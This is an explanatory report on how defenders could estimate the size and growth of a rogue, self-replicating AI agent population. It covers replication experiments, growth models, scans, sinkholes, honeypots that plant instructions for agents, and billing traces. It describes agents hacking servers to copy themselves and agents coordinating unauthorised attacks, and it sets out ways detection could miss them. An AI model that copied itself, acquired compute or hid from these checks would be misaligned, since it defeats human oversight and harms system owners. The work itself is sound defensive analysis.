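# What defenders could observe about the size and health of a rogue AI population

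## What a rogue AI population is and how its size could be defined

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, opening accounts, and logging in to other computers. A rogue AI population is a set of running agents that no one controls and that can add more agents to the set. The idea comes from researchers who study loss of control and worry that AI systems could keep obtaining computing power and starting agents on it faster than people shut them down. No one has confirmed that such a population exists.

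If a rogue AI population existed, the people trying to stop it (cloud companies, network operators, security firms, police, AI developers) would have no list of its members, only traces such as a server with strange traffic, an unexplained bill, or agents they had already shut down. They would have to decide what to count before they could use these traces to estimate how many agents were running and whether the number was rising or falling.

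### What experiments have shown so far

The most complete demonstration comes from Palisade Research. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues used a single prompt to instruct an agent to break into a target server, extract its login credentials, and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. The target ran a web application with one planted vulnerability. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests from its new machine.

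Qwen3.6-27B, an openly downloadable model that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both installed Qwen's weights rather than their own, because their developers keep their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) private. These rates exclude refusals, which were common. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and its success rate over all 124 was 7%.

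The researchers then started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a cloud machine in Canada, and left it alone. It broke into a server in the United States, installed a copy of itself and passed on the original prompt. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it there.

The test conditions were much easier than the open internet. The servers had no firewalls or intrusion detection, they stored login credentials where real web applications rarely keep them, and the agent knew its target's address in advance. Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, but they did not test this. The agents were also following instructions. The same paper says the UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts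 at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it too soon to panic, although one of them, Casanova-Mazet, saw something "genuinely new" in the trend, in which Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% within a year.

Palisade's agents needed data-centre hardware, but smaller models might not. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already carry out many of the individual steps of replication, but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026. They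 think such a replicator would be slow, with a doubling time of days, and hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

Their evidence came from separate tests. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, jointly ran one 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model server running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a network of eight emulated Android devices, each with a debugging port open to anyone, the open model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials.

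Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* pointed out that the model behind that last result, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the emulated devices. So no model small enough for a TV box has yet spread between TV boxes unaided. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this limit, calling their set-up an upper bound on real-world success, and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* records Anthropic's caveat that it has not demonstrated a rogue system spreading across real household devices.

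Together, the two studies make the scenario mechanically plausible, but they offer almost no evidence on how long such agents would last against people trying to remove them.

### Weights, machines, accounts, agents

The size of a rogue AI population could be defined in at least four ways, by counting machines, accounts, running agents or copies of the weights. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts the mathematics of population biology to this problem and counts running agents. It defines a unit as an active AI system that can help to add further units. A new copy of the weights therefore doesn't count until it is running and can help to add units. Moving or restarting an agent doesn't add to the count. A controller and its internal subagents are one unit if they act as one system, so Palisade's break-in agent and the helper it launched to do the copying were a single unit.

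The choice makes a large difference, and Palisade's records allow a comparison. Each row below covers one batch of runs, with a fresh target machine every time.

| Batch | Machines with full access gained | Machines holding the weights | Machines with a responding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second hop | 107 | 22 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 90 | 16 | 6 |
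| Qwen3.6-27B, first hop | 28 | 27 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first hop | 37 | 32 | 6 |

On the third hop, an investigator would have counted 90 hijacked machines, but only six had a model that answered. In the Opus 4.5 batch, an investigator would have counted 32 weight files but only six models that answered. Even a model that answers may not count as a member of the population, since it may never attack anything. When Air and colleagues also required the new copy to launch an agent against the next target, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B qualified.

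Machines can also outnumber agents by design. Anthropic split one model across fifteen TV boxes. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines that run malicious software under common direction), infected more than two million devices, most of them boxes of this kind. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 processors. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100s. The same computing power would therefore run 133,000 very slow agents or about 20 of Palisade's, and defenders would see two million infected devices in either case.

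In some arrangements, it is unclear what to count as a unit. Academic researchers described an AI-driven worm in June 2026. The cybersecurity professor Tom Vazdar explained to Live Science that hijacked machines with graphics processors in its network did the reasoning for lightweight agents on devices too weak to run a model. On Crawley and Tanaka's definition, a camera in that network is a unit only if the agent on it is a system of its own rather than an extension of the machine that steers it. Someone who has seized only the camera may be unable to tell which it is.

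### Where units could run

An agent needs a model to think with and a computer to act from, and it can get them in several ways that leave different records.

Stolen model access may be the cheapest way to run more agents. AI companies sell access to their models through API keys, which work like passwords, and bill usage to the key's owner. An agent with a stolen key can run more agents on the company's own hardware without copying the weights, so a search for copied weights would find none of them, however large the population grew. Agents can share a key or go through several each, so the number of abused accounts is a poor guide to the number of units.

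A rogue population that rents servers would have to earn the money, steal it or trick people out of it. Air and colleagues put the price of the single processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1 to $2 an hour, or very roughly $700 to $1,400 a month for each agent. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on the possibility of a model that "scams people for compute credits". In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that make up replication. The best of them did consistently well at working through cloud providers' sign-up and purchase pages, but struggled to install copies on the computers and keep access to them. Palisade's results suggest that installing copies has since become much easier, at least on undefended machines.

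Hijacked machines are free to the agent, and someone else pays for the electricity. Crawley and Tanaka cite cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, as the precedent. When the machines are hijacked, a unit can use anywhere from one machine, as in Palisade's chain, to fifteen or more.

A rogue population can also grow by recruiting existing AI systems, which leaves no new server or account for anyone to notice. Crawley and Tanaka count a recruited system as an added unit once it begins to take part. Their example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents used a message board inside the company's infrastructure to share vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

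### Growth, losses and a possible threshold

With the unit fixed, Crawley and Tanaka can write down how a population changes. For agents that work independently, the expected number of units after a time t is

N(t) = N(0) × exp[(kq − m)t / T]

N(0) is the number of units at the start. T is the average length of one attempt to add units, and q is the probability that a single unit's attempt succeeds. A success adds k units on average, and m is the fraction of existing units lost during one interval T, through shutdowns, expired credentials or exhausted budgets. (The paper uses the Greek letters κ, μ and τ for k, m and T.) The population grows if kq is larger than m and shrinks if kq is smaller. Dividing kq − m by T gives the net growth rate, which is units added minus units lost, per existing unit, over a stated period.

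As a hypothetical example, suppose each unit makes one attempt every two days, 15% of attempts succeed, and each success adds one unit. If defenders remove 10% of units every two days, a population of 100 doubles in about 28 days. If they remove 20% instead, it halves in about the same time.

Real figures for m are scarce, but La Nouvelle Tribune reports one from the Anthropic study. After an internet provider quarantined customers infected by the Mirai botnet, 92% of the infections were gone in 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who weren't notified. At a constant rate of loss, these figures imply about 0.18 and 0.10 losses per unit per day. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller model in Anthropic's tests took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on new hardware, and the larger one took 71 to 150. If every unit added one more every 150 hours, the population would gain 0.16 per unit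 per day, so it would grow if customers weren't notified and shrink slightly under quarantine. The comparison is rough because Mirai was ordinary malware, and an AI agent might find its way back into a cleaned device.

In this version of the model size is irrelevant to growth, because twice as many agents make twice as many additions and suffer twice as many losses. Collaboration changes that. Crawley and Tanaka's second version has all N units pool their work on one attempt per interval. A success lets every unit in, so to speak, and adds kN units. The chance of success rises with the size of the group:

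p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of tested size N_ref, and β measures the gain from collaboration, with each doubling of the group multiplying its chance of failure by 2^(−β). The population grows when p(N) exceeds m/k. In the paper's worked example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate m/k is 20% and β is 0.035. A population of 16 therefore shrinks, while one above about 463 grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and the critical size is a population threshold.

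The number 463 deserves little weight. The formula gives about 86 if β is 0.07, and about 2,900 if losses are a quarter higher. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and say it doesn't make precise predictions about real populations. Nobody has measured β for the task of adding units, and OpenAI's published data on teams of agents in cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. The model assumes that computing power never runs short and that a large population loses the same share of its members as a small one, though a large one might well attract more attention. The model also describes only the average outcome. At a 10% success rate, nine intervals in ten bring only losses, so an actual population might shrink for long stretches between rare jumps in size.

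If such thresholds exist, they matter a great deal to defenders, because once takedowns pushed a population below its threshold, it would tend to keep shrinking without further effort. They are also one reason to look for early warning signals, which are statistical changes in a time series that may precede a collapse.

### Size is not health

A headcount omits most of the factors that determine a population's future. From here on, "health" means a population's capacity to persist and grow: its net growth rate, its reserves of compute and money, and the variety among its units.

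A population's health can improve while its size stays the same. In Anthropic's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model set itself up on new hardware 45% of the time. When each generation left notes for the next, the rate rose to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Agents that did this in the wild would raise q in the growth equation, but the count of units would not change until the extra successes had occurred.

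A large population can also be in poor health. For example, one population might have 1,000 agents that all depend on one stolen key, while another has 200 spread over rented servers, hijacked machines and several different models. The first is five times the size, but revoking the key would end it. Stored copies of weights also contribute to a population's health. They count as reserves rather than units, because the population can use them to rebuild after a takedown.

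### From sightings to units

Defenders observe neither size nor health directly. They collect sightings, recorded traces that somebody attributes to the population, and the link between sightings and units is

expected sightings = units × detection probability + false positives

Detection probability is the chance that a given unit is noticed in a given period. False positives are sightings caused by something other than a rogue AI. The agents in Palisade's experiment gave defenders plenty to notice. They made transfers of up to 119 gigabytes, used graphics processors heavily, started new model-serving processes and scanned networks. But engineers who run AI systems move large models between servers every day, and these transfers could easily be mistaken for replication. Detection may also be slow. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for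 companies to detect an intrusion.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 units are running, each has a 5% chance of being noticed in a month, and 10 sightings a month are false. Defenders should expect 30 sightings a month. If they record 40 the next month, the population may have grown to 600, or it may still be 400 and either the chance of noticing each unit has risen to 7.5% or the number of false sightings has doubled to 20.

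Estimating the number of units from sightings magnifies every uncertainty. Thirty sightings, with between 5 and 15 false positives and a detection probability between 2% and 10%, could mean anywhere from 150 to 1,250 units. The equation also assumes that each unit produces at most one sighting per period. A single model spread over fifteen TV boxes could produce fifteen sightings, so an analyst would have to merge the duplicates first or replace the detection probability with the average number of sightings per unit.

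A rogue population's growth is easier to estimate than its size. If detection probability stays the same and false positives are few, defenders can estimate growth from the ratio of this month's sightings to last month's, even without knowing how large the population is. But detection probability seldom stays the same, because it changes whenever defenders add staff, sensors or rules, and whenever the agents get better at hiding.

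## Counting from the network: scans, sinkholes and decoys

Security researchers have been counting hostile machines on the internet for about twenty years, mostly without help from the machines' owners. They can send a request to every address and record which ones reply (a scan), take over an address to which infected machines report (a sinkhole), or set up a decoy machine and wait for someone to attack it (a honeypot). Defenders could use any of these methods to collect dated sightings of a rogue AI population. Their estimates of its size may be unreliable, though. One team counted an ordinary botnet in several ways over the same ten days and got figures that differed by a factor of 25.

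### Scanning for model servers

A server is a program that accepts connections from the internet at a numerical address and a numbered port. To count one type of server, a researcher sends a short request to its usual port at every public address and records which addresses give the expected reply. The older numbering system, IPv4, has fewer than four billion public addresses, so it is practical to repeat the scan every day. The newer one, IPv6, has far too many addresses to try them all.

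The longest such series for AI models tracks Ollama, a free program for running language models on the user's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, searched for open Ollama servers with the scanning company Censys over 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

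The 175,108 is a running total, and few of the hosts were reachable for long. More than a third (36%) appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, produced nearly 76% of the observations. These frequent hosts had about 240 observations each, which is consistent with a scan that recorded each reachable host roughly once a day. If so, the average of about 24,700 observations a day implies that around 25,000 hosts were reachable on a typical day, a seventh of the total.

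A scan's count can depend more on the choice of scanner than on any change in what it measures. In September 2025, Cisco's security group Talos searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 1,139 open Ollama servers worldwide. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the query in April 2026 and got more than 25,000. The post acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't account for a 22-fold rise. However, SentinelLABS and Censys had already found some 23,000 long-lived hosts during 2025, and Shodan's index had probably missed nearly all of them in September. This suggests that better recognition could account for most of the rise.

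If these figures were used to count rogue agents, almost all of the hosts counted would be false positives. People presumably set up nearly all of the servers, and SentinelLABS did not look for rogue agents among them. Almost half the hosts advertised a model that can call tools, meaning that it can run code or operate other software, but this doesn't show that an agent is using it. If 200 rogue agents each ran an open Ollama server and their number doubled, a daily count of 25,000 would rise by 0.8%, which would be too small to notice amid the ordinary coming and going of hosts. Following up each host would also be hard, because SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the entries, depending on the method, and many of the rest were on home connections.

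A larger problem is that a rogue agent has no reason to open its model server to the internet. If it leaves Ollama on its default setting and makes only outgoing connections, no scan will find it. An agent that uses a model through a stolen API key has no model server at all. An agent could also use someone else's server. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send work to open Ollama hosts without paying or logging in. If ten agents did this on the same host, a scanner would record one hobbyist's server.

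The scan is more useful for measuring the free computing power available to such a population, which bears on its health. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were up 87% of the time on average. If the number of these hosts fell, a population running on borrowed servers would have less room to grow, whatever its present size.

### Sinkholes and the Torpig takeover

In many botnets, each infected machine (a bot) contacts a command server at an address it gets from its own code. If defenders seize or register that address and point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, the bots contact that server instead. Few other machines contact the address, so a sinkhole produces far fewer false positives than a scan.

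*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers did this to Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details. Every week, Torpig's bots computed new domain names from the date and tried them in order until a server gave a valid reply. The researchers worked out the formula, saw that the criminals had not yet bought the names for the coming weeks, and registered them. On 25 January 2009, the bots switched to the new names and began contacting the researchers' server every 20 minutes. One of the researchers' domains was suspended on 31 January after an abuse complaint, but a backup kept the data coming. On 4 February, the criminals sent out an update with a new formula, which ended the data collection after ten days.

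Each Torpig bot sent an identifier, usually derived from the serial number of the machine's hard disk. The researchers could therefore compare the number of infected machines with the number of IP addresses, which is the only figure available for most botnets.

| Quantity | Count |
|---|---|
| Addresses seen over ten days | 1,247,642 |
| Bots seen over ten days | 182,800 |
| Addresses seen per day (median) | 182,058 |
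| Bots online at the same time (median) | 49,272 |

Any of these could truthfully be called the size of Torpig. Two years earlier, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues had traced many contradictory claims about botnets to this ambiguity. They distinguished a botnet's footprint, the total number of machines it has ever infected, from its live population, the number connected at one time. One of the botnets they tracked had a footprint of 48,500 and a live population that never exceeded 3,000.

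The live population of rogue AIs is much closer than the footprint to N, the number of units in the growth equation. The footprint is a running total, so it wouldn't fall even if defenders removed every agent.

The bots that Rajab and colleagues tracked could also inflate a count by opening extra connections under new names when commanded to. Twenty botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000 machines created nearly 2.4 million of these cloned connections. An AI agent that launches a dozen subagents, each with its own connection, would inflate a count in the same way while remaining one unit.

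The Torpig sinkhole also gave a direct count of new infections, which neither a scan nor a honeypot provides. A newly infected machine sent a blank time stamp on first contact, and Stone-Gross and colleagues counted 49,294 such machines in the ten days. They could not count losses the same way, because a machine that stopped reporting might have been cleaned or just switched off. The early data would also have misled anyone looking for growth, because more than 75% of all the bots the researchers saw first appeared in the first 48 hours, mostly because the researchers had only just begun to look.

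### Why addresses mislead

Counting addresses can overstate or understate the number of machines. Internet providers often change home customers' addresses (address churn), so one machine appears as several. An office or household router can put many machines behind one address, so they appear as one.

Suppose a botnet has 1,000 machines. 600 are in separate homes, where the provider changes each address once a day, and the other 400 are in 100 offices, where four machines share one fixed address. A sinkhole would record 700 addresses on any one day, which is 30% too few, and 6,100 over ten days, which is about six times the true number. If defenders then cleaned three machines in every office, the botnet would lose 300 machines but the daily count would still be 700. If the home provider started changing addresses twice a day, the daily count would rise to 1,300 without any new infections.

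Counting IP addresses could overstate or understate the number of machines in the Torpig botnet. One infected machine used 694 addresses in ten days. German bots averaged more than 13 addresses each and American bots fewer than 3, so ranking countries by addresses put Italy and Germany well ahead of the United States, which had the most infected machines. But Stone-Gross and colleagues also found 9,336 bots sharing only 2,753 addresses.

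Shorter counting periods made address counts much more accurate. Within a single hour, the number of addresses exceeded the number of bots by about 1%, because the bots reported every 20 minutes and few addresses changed that fast. Over a day, the gap was 36.5%. Defenders could not rely on shorter periods to count AI agents, which have no fixed reporting schedule. An agent that connected to a watched server every few days from a home network might use a new address each time.

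Counts from different sinkholes can even move in different directions. In 2012, security firms' estimates of Flashback, a botnet of Apple Macs, ranged from half a million to a million machines on the same day. According to Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements*, one firm later reported a drop to tens of thousands while another still saw 700,000 machines reporting in. If bots stop at the first server that gives a valid reply, as Torpig's did, one firm's sinkhole can keep them from reaching another's, and the second firm will record a collapse that hasn't happened. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, concluded in 2011 that people who publish botnet sizes also have good reason to exaggerate them, as eWeek's *Botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses survey* reported.

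### Populations with no central address

A sinkhole needs an address that the whole population contacts, and a rogue AI population may not have one. The copies in Palisade's chain needed no orders beyond the prompt they inherited. Even a population that did coordinate could be hard to intercept. Conficker, another botnet, generated 50,000 possible domain names a day, and Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that buying all of them would cost at least $91 million a year. AI agents wouldn't need to generate domain names this way, since they could search for each other or agree on a new meeting place when they lost the old one. Agents that rely on a commercial model do all contact its provider, but to count them the provider would have to tell them apart from its legitimate customers.

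The closest precedent is Storm, a botnet whose machines passed commands to one another over a peer-to-peer network. Researchers counted it by crawling, which means asking one member for the addresses of others, asking those for more, and continuing until no new ones appear. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, 2008) describes the problems with building such a crawler. Unrelated programs used the same network, so some of the members were not infected. Addresses did not match machines one to one. The crawler also picked up the activity of people studying or fighting the botnet, some of whom planted false entries to disrupt it. Stone-Gross and colleagues add that a bug in Storm made its identifiers unreliable, and that probing a network can pollute it. On Torpig, a botnet that was easier to observe, they identified 114 machines that probably belonged to researchers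 and other curious visitors, and subtracted them.

People have already started searching for AI agents in a similar way. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, took published data about websites where AI agents had posted messages and had his own AI agent search for more. It looked for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds are a few posts, and nobody has independently confirmed many of them.

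The number of agents can't be worked out from fourteen websites, since one agent can post under several names and many agents can share a site. The method starts from the names and phrases of known agents, so it is also more likely to find agents that resemble them. As more people send out agents to look for agents, any traces the searchers leave will have to be subtracted from the total, as the researchers' machines were in the Torpig count.

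### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a machine with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to log in is suspect. Ordinary honeypots mostly record automated scripts that try common passwords on every address they can reach. To find AI agents in this traffic, Palisade Research set up a honeypot with a test that scripts should fail (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*).

Researchers ran a decoy login service at ten addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that looked sensitive, and had it listed on search engines that hackers use. They hid instructions for language models in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in files on the machine. One was written as a note from the agent's owner, with an instruction to enter a particular command before continuing its task. A script can't interpret these instructions, but an agent may follow them. If it does,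 the decoy sends a question that takes understanding to answer, such as the name of the first US president. If the agent answers, the decoy sends a further prompt about its original instructions.

A curious human could also pass this test, so Reworr and Volkov timed the replies. In their trials, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. Most scripts were as fast as the agents, so speed alone would not have told them apart. In one real session, the visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers concluded it was probably a person.

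In the three months or so up to January 2025, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight suspected agents. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 suspected agents, three of which had also passed the timing test. The figure of 14 counts attempts rather than distinct agents. Those attempts came from seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses accounted for six of them.

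These totals are hard to interpret as a time series. The honeypot picked up eight suspects in its first three months and six in the next ten and a half months or so, a drop of nearly 80% in the monthly rate. A real decline of that size would be surprising, because AI agents became far better at hacking during 2025. The monthly number of ordinary attacks also fell by about 70%, which suggests that the honeypot had become less exposed, perhaps because fewer of its addresses were online or because attackers had learned to avoid them. Dividing suspects by total attempts removes most of the drop, leaving about one suspect per million attempts at first and 0.7 later. With so few cases, chance alone could explain the remaining difference.

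A honeypot could easily miss a large population. If 1,000 rogue agents each tried 1,000 random addresses a day, together they would hit one of ten decoys about once a year. Agents that scanned the whole internet with a fast tool would find the decoys much sooner, while agents that rented their servers and attacked nobody would never appear. The test also depends on agents following planted instructions, because an agent that ignores them looks like a script. As AI developers get better at training models to resist such tricks, the test will identify fewer agents, even if more visit.

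*Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind AI-driven attacks, surveys newer decoys designed to collect more information from each visit. AgentSnare adds fake files and services in response to the intruding agent's actions, to keep it busy in the decoy. BlackSea plants booby-trapped files that run code on the attacker's machine to reveal what is operating there. Attackers have adapted too, and researchers have built agents that skip any machine they suspect of being a honeypot.

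Identifying the model would help defenders measure how varied a population is, which is part of its health. It would help less with counting agents, because 500 agents that run the same model with the same software would leave much the same fingerprint as one. None of this establishes that an agent is rogue, since a criminal's hacking tool or a security company's test agent might respond to a decoy exactly as a self-spreading agent would. The prompt that asks for the agent's original instructions could in principle show whether it is rogue, but it did not elicit them in the one fast session that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail.

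### How visibility shrinks

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines what traces an AI agent leaves and who could see them, rather than starting with an instrument. The research organisation Arcadia Impact ran the study, which appeared in June and concerns open-source intelligence, meaning investigation from publicly available information. The chapter on infrastructure draws on published work and four expert interviews, and it sorts agents by where they run.

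| Where the agent runs | What an outsider might see | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|
| In a company's cloud, using a commercial model | Mistakes, such as an unprotected dashboard or leaked log files | The company and the model's provider |
| Inside a software vendor's product | The vendor's general security record and published lists of components | The vendor |
| On a local machine, with the model at a provider | Look-ups of the provider's address and connections to it | The machine's owner, network operators and the provider |
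| Entirely on a local machine | Almost nothing, apart from flaws or leaks in public code | The machine's owner |

If a rogue population recruited AI systems that organisations already use, those systems might run in a company's cloud or a vendor's product, and an outsider would learn of it mainly by accident. A population that spread by breaking into machines would more likely use a provider's model with stolen keys or run everything locally. If it used stolen keys, its traffic to the provider could in principle reveal it, and one interviewee called monitoring that traffic the most reliable detection method available. If it ran locally, its remaining internet traffic can look like ordinary browsing, and the detailed record of what it does stays on the machine.

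Several experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were not very worried about fully local agents, because they thought models on consumer hardware reasoned too poorly. Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 results make their view less reassuring. If small models become good enough, a population could move from rented or stolen model access to local machines, and defenders would see fewer traces of it even if no unit had stopped.

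The interviewees also suggested fingerprints that agents might leave on the systems they build or break into. Agents may favour certain domain names or cloud companies, or put emojis where a human engineer wouldn't, such as in automated health checks. A spreading agent might also repair the security hole it came in through, to keep others out. The emoji idea rests on a single anecdote. A repaired hole is weak evidence of an AI, because ordinary botnets have long shut out their rivals. One interviewee pointed out that agents increasingly write new infrastructure for each job, so there may be no common fingerprint. Another thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended watching for harmful activity whoever is behind it. That advice is of little use for estimating the size of a rogue population, because it would count human and AI attackers together.

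A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had never really worked, and that signatures people wrote for known threats had done better. But writing a signature requires a confirmed example, and nobody has one of a rogue AI population. Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the sources for their list describe the traces agents can produce, but not how many of those traces survive in practice or how long companies keep the logs.

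The only outside record of a fully local agent may be a report from someone who dealt with it. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, so an analyst could plot the number of reports per month. That number would depend on whether people realised they had dealt with an AI and took the trouble to report it. No government or company has committed to investigating these reports.

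## Traces in compute use, billing and payments

Even an agent that no scan or decoy detects needs a processor. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. That is about 54 billion operations per token for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself through four countries in Palisade's experiment. An agent that uses no computing power can't act or add units.

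Somebody pays for the computing power that rogue AIs use, and the payment usually leaves a record with a date and an amount. Cloud companies, model developers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges already keep such records, so defenders could in principle assemble a time series from them. But the records show hours, requests or dollars, not the number of agents.

| Record | What it counts | Why the number of agents could differ |
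|---|---|---|
| Graphics-processor hours | Time on rented or owned processors | Agents can share a processor, and a large model needs several |
| Model API calls | Requests to a company's model | One busy agent can send as many requests as a hundred quiet ones |
| Disputed bills | Charges that a customer noticed and rejected | Many customers don't check their bills closely |
| Stolen-credential reports | Keys that somebody found to be stolen | Thieves share and resell keys |
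| Account sign-ups | New customers | One agent can open many accounts, or none |
| Card and cryptocurrency payments | Transfers of money | Agents can pool money, and those on hijacked machines may pay nothing |

The reporting delay also varies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, records a new server or a call to a model in its event log within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to reach the billing data, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. Customers dispute a bill later still, because they have to notice the charge first.

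### Watching the model providers

Bollinger and colleagues agree with the interviewee who favoured monitoring traffic to the companies that run large models, and call it "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available". The interviewee, a cybersecurity director, told them that a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors, and 72 or more if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token but must keep them all in memory. They argue that few companies can run such models for customers, so an agent that depends on such a model must send a request to one of these companies for every step of its reasoning, however well it disguises everything else.

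This shows that the traffic must exist, but not that defenders can pick it out. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that so many developers now send requests to these companies that volume alone is not a reliable signal, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. Legitimate use is heavy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding tools. A rogue agent would be hard to distinguish from a busy programmer if it sent about as many requests.

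How much defenders can see also depends on who they are. A network operator sees an encrypted connection to an address, but Canale and Soulis explain that the address may reveal little. The provider may use a content-delivery network that also serves unrelated websites. The agent may connect through an aggregator, which resells many companies' models from a single address, or through a relay with an innocuous domain name.

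Canale and Soulis tried to improve on this with a detector that runs on the Windows computer itself and matches each connection to the domain name the computer had looked up. On a test bench with 12 synthetic agents, it detected every agent in most of the five runs. However, when a provider used a shared delivery network, the match worked only for the one to five minutes that Windows remembered the look-up. An agent that connected intermittently appeared in only about one scan in three. The machine's owner must also agree to run the detector, and an agent that had taken over the machine could presumably switch the detector off.

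The provider sees far more than either, including the account, the key, the payment method and often the text of the requests. The claim about the best detection point is more convincing if it refers to these records. Bollinger and colleagues suggest in their summary that outsiders could watch this point without privileged access. That seems optimistic, and they rate the feasibility as only medium in their own table. Even the provider's records can be incomplete, because some providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs.

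An agent that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) sends no requests to a model company, so the company has no usage to flag and no key to revoke. Air and colleagues point out that small open models are improving quickly, and that a capable system could lower its hardware needs by switching to a smaller model, training a small model to imitate a large one, or using more efficient software. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees instead expected advanced AI to move towards the big cloud companies, because the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026. Higher prices would affect an agent that hijacks hardware much less than one that rents it.

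Agents that escape the model providers may still leave records elsewhere. If an agent rents a processor and runs its own weights there, the cloud company bills for the hours, although it may not know which model is running. If the agent hijacks a machine, the owner may notice slower performance or a higher electricity bill. The cybersecurity director thought that jumps in processor use and unauthorised new hardware would be the most visible signs of a self-hosted agent.

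A series based on the providers' data can fall because agents have moved, even if the population hasn't shrunk. If 500 agents use stolen keys and 300 of them switch to open models on rented servers, the providers would see a 60% fall, and the cloud companies might see a few hundred new customers.

### What theft of model access shows

Thieves already run AI models at other people's expense, and these thefts give some idea of how such use is discovered. The cloud-security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. In the case it described, attackers broke into a system through a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, stole cloud credentials, and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account. They meant to sell the access to other criminals while the victim paid.

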